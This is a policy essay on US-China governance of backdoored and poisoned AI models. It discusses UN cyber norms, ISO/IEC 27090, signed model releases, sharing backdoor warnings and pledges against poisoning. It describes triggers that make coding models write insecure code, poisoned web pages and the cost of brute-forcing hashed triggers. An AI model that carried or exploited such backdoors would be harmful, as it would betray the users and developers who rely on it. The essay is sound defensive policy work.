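In 2015 experts from 20 countries, including China, Russia and the US, agreed on 11 norms for how states should behave in cyberspace. Under the norm on supply chains, reproduced in Digital Watch's *UN Cyber Norm I*, states should take "reasonable steps" to protect the supply chain's integrity, so that people can trust the products they use, and should "seek to prevent" the use of "harmful hidden functions". A backdoor in a model fits that phrase well, although the experts were thinking of routers and software. In their report (United Nations, 2015), the experts also encourage states to promote responsible reporting of vulnerabilities.

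A state can meet the norm on hidden functions with little effort, because it only has to try to prevent them and the norm does not explicitly ban governments from installing such functions themselves. The norms are also voluntary, which the Swiss foundation ICT4Peace (2019) took to mean that each party decides whether to conform.

States have observed the norm poorly. In 2020 the Washington Post revealed that the CIA had secretly owned Crypto AG, a Swiss maker of cipher machines, and rigged its products so that American spies could read customers' messages. The CIA kept the company until 2018, three years after American experts had agreed to the norm. In 2020 hackers hid a backdoor in software updates from the American company SolarWinds, which about 18,000 customers installed. The US government blamed Russian foreign intelligence, and the Russian government denied it. That year, US prosecutors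 also charged a group of Chinese hackers with altering software companies' code to hack those companies' customers. The UN has no body that investigates such cases.

China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, proposed the Global Initiative on Data Security on 8 September 2020 (Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *The Chinese Side Proposes a Global Initiative on Data Security*, 2020). A month earlier, the US had expanded a programme to keep Chinese companies out of its telecoms and cloud networks. DigiChina's *China Proposes ‘Global Data Security Initiative’* contrasts the initiative with the Trump administration's approach and notes that China presented it as open to input from other governments.

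The *Global Initiative on Data Security* (Xinhua, 2020) calls on states to oppose mass surveillance of other states and the theft of important data from their critical infrastructure. Its clause on backdoors applies to companies, which should not install them to obtain users' data illegally or to control or manipulate users' systems. Companies should also promise to tell customers promptly about serious vulnerabilities.

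The backdoor clause applies only to companies, so it doesn't cover an intelligence service that plants a backdoor without the company's knowledge. The word "illegally" may also allow a backdoor that a country's own law authorises. A coding assistant that writes a security hole when triggered would probably breach the clause, because the hole lets someone control the user's system. A careers chatbot that ranks an applicant first because of an odd phrase might not breach it, since the chatbot takes no data and controls no device.

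The Arab League joined China in a version of the initiative in 2021, and five Central Asian states did so in 2022. DigiChina found that China's promotion of it slowed notably during 2021. The US never joined, and no government seems to have published a check of whether companies comply.

### What the current channels cover

The most specific international text is ISO/IEC 27090, which ISO/IEC (2026) published on 14 October 2026. It is guidance on security threats to AI systems, so a company can't fail it. IsecT, a security consultancy, says in its guide *ISO/IEC 27090* (2026) that the text covers at least a dozen threats, including data poisoning and model poisoning, with about a page on how each attack works, what it could do, and how to detect and limit it. IsecT criticises the text for largely ignoring insiders, which would leave out the dishonest annotator and the intern whom ByteDance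 accused of sabotage.

China was in a position to influence the text. The ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2026) list of officers includes Lin Yanghuichen, from China's standards administration, on the support team of the working group that wrote it, alongside an American, Eric Hibbard. Chinese experts also lead the parent committee's advisory groups on strategy and operations. The list doesn't name the standard's editors, so it is evidence of access rather than influence. SESEC reported that TC260 hosted more than 30 international experts, including the parent committee's chairman, at its standards week in Kunming in September 2025.

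Foreign companies also have some access to Chinese standard-setting. TC260 set up a working group on AI security in spring 2026. It has 89 member organisations, including the Chinese subsidiaries of Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Dell and Siemens, according to SESEC's *SAC/TC260 First Standards Week of 2026* (2026). A new study group compares Chinese standards with international ones and promotes Chinese proposals abroad. One standard proposed during the Standards Week, on protecting AI users' personal information, calls for regular backdoor detection. SESEC says it is aligned with European, American and ISO frameworks.

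China's diplomatic texts are vaguer. The Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025) calls for better management of data security when developers collect training data, and for countries to share information about AI threats. The plan also pairs data security with more diverse training data, as translated in China Government Network's *Action Plan on Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Data poisoning fits under data security, but the plan sets no specific check for it. A July 2026 follow-up promotes open-source development and a larger supply of high-quality data, according to Shanghai Municipal Government's *China to step up global cooperation on AI* (2026).

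The 2026 International AI Safety Report, which Yoshua Bengio chaired with input from experts nominated by more than 30 countries, reviews scientific evidence and doesn't recommend policies. It can give negotiators a common set of facts, but nothing it contains on data poisoning binds any government.

At a Washington summit in September 2026, the US and China agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI and to create a line for reporting AI incidents to each other. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which are nearly identical except that the White House uses "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for AI. Neither quoted passage mentions poisoning, tampering or backdoors.

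According to ChinaTechNews.com's *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two sides expected to exchange best practices for pre-release testing of advanced models before their next summit, in Shenzhen in November. That exchange could include tests for backdoors, though Bessent doesn't seem to have mentioned them. The incident line was still mostly an outline two days before the leaders met. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement of who would staff it or what would happen after an alert.

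Britain wants a broader agreement, the Manchester Compact, during its G20 presidency in 2027. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) proposes four guardrails for it: human control, openness about risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial use. The announcement doesn't mention poisoning, backdoors or tampering either, but a backdoored model would break the first guardrail, which includes being able to tell when an AI is going wrong. The UK's AI Security Institute is due to publish details of new international standards before the G20 meets in Miami, so there is still time to add something on integrity.

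### Reasons to agree, and reasons not to

Developers in China and the United States build on some of the same models and data. American companies such as Airbnb use Chinese models, and Chinese developers train on English web pages and public code from around the world. If an attacker poisons a popular programming forum, developers in Beijing and San Francisco may both collect the poisoned pages. Standards bodies in the two countries also recognize similar threats, and TC260's framework and NIST's list both include poisoning and backdoors.

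In September 2024, the Chinese companies Ant Group, Tencent and Baidu had already joined the American companies Microsoft, Google and Meta in producing a security standard for the supply chains of large language models. Chen and Feng write in *New AI supply chain standard brings together Ant, Tencent, Baidu and Microsoft* that the standard is meant to guard against risks including model tampering. It came from an industry academy working under a UN framework, so it required no concessions from any government.

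Bessent argues for cooperation on shared risks, partly to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". Xi Jinping also called for the United States and China to address AI security risks, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). At the same meeting, Trump said the United States opposed global rules that could constrain AI. The United States might still accept a voluntary technical standard, but probably not a treaty.

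The chairmen of the two House committees that investigated Chinese models care more about keeping the models out of federal contracts than about making them trustworthy. For them, a signature proving that a model came from Alibaba would be useful mainly for identifying models to remove.

### Common definitions

This is the easiest of four possible rules. The existing Chinese and American descriptions of poisoning overlap, and both countries' national bodies had a chance to comment on ISO/IEC 27090, which could serve as a shared text. China often adopts international standards, and its version of ISO/IEC 27001, the best-known standard for managing information security, was identical to the original. TC260 could do the same with ISO/IEC 27090, or at least borrow its terms when it next revises GB/T 45652. Anyone could check compliance by reading the resulting standard.

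False content is the hardest part of poisoning to define jointly. Agencies in both countries already use "poisoning" for planted falsehoods, but the two governments disagree about which statements are false, for example on Tibet and Taiwan. If the shared definition depended on whether content is true, each government could call the other's newspapers a poisoning campaign. Such a definition would also miss attacks that contain nothing false, like the forum tutorial with the odd comment.

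A better definition would depend on concealment. For example, it could cover data that someone secretly plants or alters to make a model behave in a way its developer did not intend. It would exclude most ordinary GEO, as well as opinions that a newspaper publishes openly, even if the editor hopes that chatbots will learn from them. An anonymous campaign of false vaccine articles might be classified either way, because the attacker hides their identity but publishes the content openly. Negotiators could leave such cases to national law and agree only on triggers and tampering.

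A government could agree to a shared definition of "poisoning" and still apply the term to anything it dislikes, but it would gain little directly and other countries would notice.

### Signed releases of open-weight models

Neither China nor the United States requires developers to sign the models they release. The European standard EN 304 223 requires hashes, and NVIDIA already signs its own models. A shared rule could have three parts:

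1. The developer signs each release and publishes its public key in several places, so that an attacker who takes over one website can't replace it everywhere.
2. Sites that host models check the signature before showing a developer's name next to a file.
3. Anyone who fine-tunes a model signs the new version and includes the hash of the original.

The third part would help customers as well as investigators. If Cursor's developer had published the hash of Composer 2's base model, customers would have known that the base model came from Moonshot.

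The two sides would need to accept each other's cryptography. Chinese government systems use a national signature algorithm called SM2, while Western tools mostly use others. This is manageable because ISO included SM2 in an international standard in 2018, and a developer can sign the same file with both SM2 and another algorithm.

Checking a signature is quick and doesn't need the developer's help, but it is harder to catch a developer that signs two versions, a clean one for the public and a backdoored one for a particular customer. A public log could expose this if every valid signature had to appear in it and nobody could delete entries. The customer would look up its file's hash and find either that the hash was missing or that nobody else had the same file.

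An intelligence service would gain the most from cheating. If it stole a developer's secret key, or forced the developer to use the key, a model altered by the service would look genuine. The log would still contain the extra entry, so a careful developer could notice the theft and cancel the key, but a developer acting under orders would keep quiet.

Signing models would mainly help against third parties who upload altered copies. Both governments have good reason to solve this problem, and solving it requires little trust between them.

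### Telling each other about backdoors

Suppose a laboratory in Shanghai finds that a certain comment makes a popular American open-weight model write insecure code. Companies in both countries use the model and would benefit from a quick warning. GB/T 45654 requires a provider to repair the backdoor in its own service, but not to tell anyone else. US law has no general requirement to tell other users either.

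Existing Chinese rules may make it harder to share warnings about compromised models across borders. Since September 2021, companies that make network products have had to report vulnerabilities to the industry ministry within two days. People who find a vulnerability cannot give undisclosed details to foreign organisations or individuals, except the product's maker. It is unclear whether a backdoor in a model counts as a product vulnerability. If it does, a Chinese laboratory that found one in an American model could give the details to the developer but not to the developer's foreign customers. In 2023 Dakota Cary and Kristin Del Rosso reported for the Atlantic Council that the ministry's system passes vulnerability data to the Ministry of State Security.

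American agencies also keep secret some of the software flaws they find. Under a process that the White House published in 2017, officials weigh whether to disclose a flaw or keep it for intelligence work. That approach is hard to reconcile with a promise to report every backdoor.

The new incident line would be a sensible place to start, if both sides agreed on what belongs in a warning. A useful warning would include the hash of the affected model, the trigger and an example of the bad output. The other side could then run the model to test the claim, which would discourage governments from inventing a backdoor to damage a rival's sales. This test would work well for a trigger that almost always succeeds, but badly for a claim like CrowdStrike's, where the prompt only made insecure code somewhat more likely.

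But a warning also shows people how to use the backdoor. Software companies often keep a flaw secret until they have released a fix, but a developer can't recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded. A partial solution is to give operators a hash of the trigger, which their filters compare with hashes of the phrases users type. This fails if the trigger is short. A good graphics card can test ten billion guesses a second against common hash functions, so an attacker could try every three-word phrase from a 50,000-word vocabulary in about three and a half hours.

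Nobody can verify that a state has reported every backdoor it knows about. An intelligence agency that finds a trigger in a model its rival uses can exploit it quietly, and the rival will probably never learn when the agency found it. The agency's strongest incentive to report is that its own country may use the same model. A modest rule might therefore cover only backdoors found by companies and public testing institutes, and exclude those found by intelligence agencies.

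### A pledge not to poison civilian models

The most ambitious rule would commit each state not to poison the training data of another country's civilian models or implant behaviour in those models. The UN norm already comes fairly close to this, and both countries' criminal laws punish breaking into a developer's computers. In practice, neither country prosecutes its own intelligence officers for doing so abroad under orders.

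Trump and Xi have shown they will make promises that are hard to check. According to Bessent, they agreed in Shenzhen that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). An outsider can't see who made a decision inside a command centre, and would find it just as hard to identify who planted 250 poisoned web pages.

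A simple calculation shows the difficulty. Let *G* be what a state gains from an undetected backdoor, *C* the cost if others prove it responsible, *d* the chance that somebody finds the backdoor, and *a* the chance that investigators can then prove who planted it. A state that cares only about costs and benefits will cheat if

G > d · a · C

If the chance of detection, *d*, is 30 percent and the chance of attribution, *a*, is 20 percent, which are guesses, the chance of being caught is 6 percent. The penalty would then have to be about 17 times the gain to deter cheating. Better detection would help, but investigators would still have to trace an anonymous forum post to a government.

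The closest precedent is the September 2015 agreement in which Barack Obama and Xi Jinping promised not to use hacking to steal trade secrets for commercial advantage. The security company FireEye reported a sharp fall in intrusions by groups based in China by mid-2016, although the decline had begun a year before the agreement. In November 2018 Rob Joyce, a senior NSA official, said China had gone well beyond the agreement's limits. A pledge not to tamper with models would be harder to monitor, because a well-hidden backdoor is harder to recognise than stolen files.

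Military interest makes the problem worse. In 2025 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, started a programme called SABER to find weaknesses in the American military's battlefield AI by attacking it, with data poisoning among the methods it considers. This is defensive work that any responsible army should do, but learning to poison the AI in one's own drones also teaches a team much about how to poison an enemy's. Generals are unlikely to give up that option while they think the other side has it.

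Restricting the pledge to civilian models wouldn't neatly separate civilian from military uses, because both can rely on the same model. In 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to China's army had built a military tool on Llama, Meta's open-weight model. A backdoor in Llama could have given an American agency a way into that tool, but it would also have reached the many ordinary companies that use the model. A state that planted such a backdoor could claim that it was aiming at the military user and so hadn't broken the pledge.

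It is also unclear how the pledge would treat propaganda. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, found that ten leading chatbots repeated false claims from a pro-Kremlin network of websites about a third of the time. Much of this is probably retrieval poisoning, but whoever runs the network can describe it as publishing. A pledge broad enough to forbid it would also restrict a lot of legitimate speech, and would require China and the US to trust each other's judgment of what is false.

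A narrower promise has a better chance. The states that accepted the 2015 norms have already agreed not to damage critical infrastructure through cyberattacks, so they could state that this commitment covers backdoors in models that run hospitals, power grids or water systems. The promise would be just as hard to verify, but a state caught breaking it would face worse consequences, and there would be less room for argument about propaganda. States would also give up less, because an army can disable a drone without poisoning a hospital's model.
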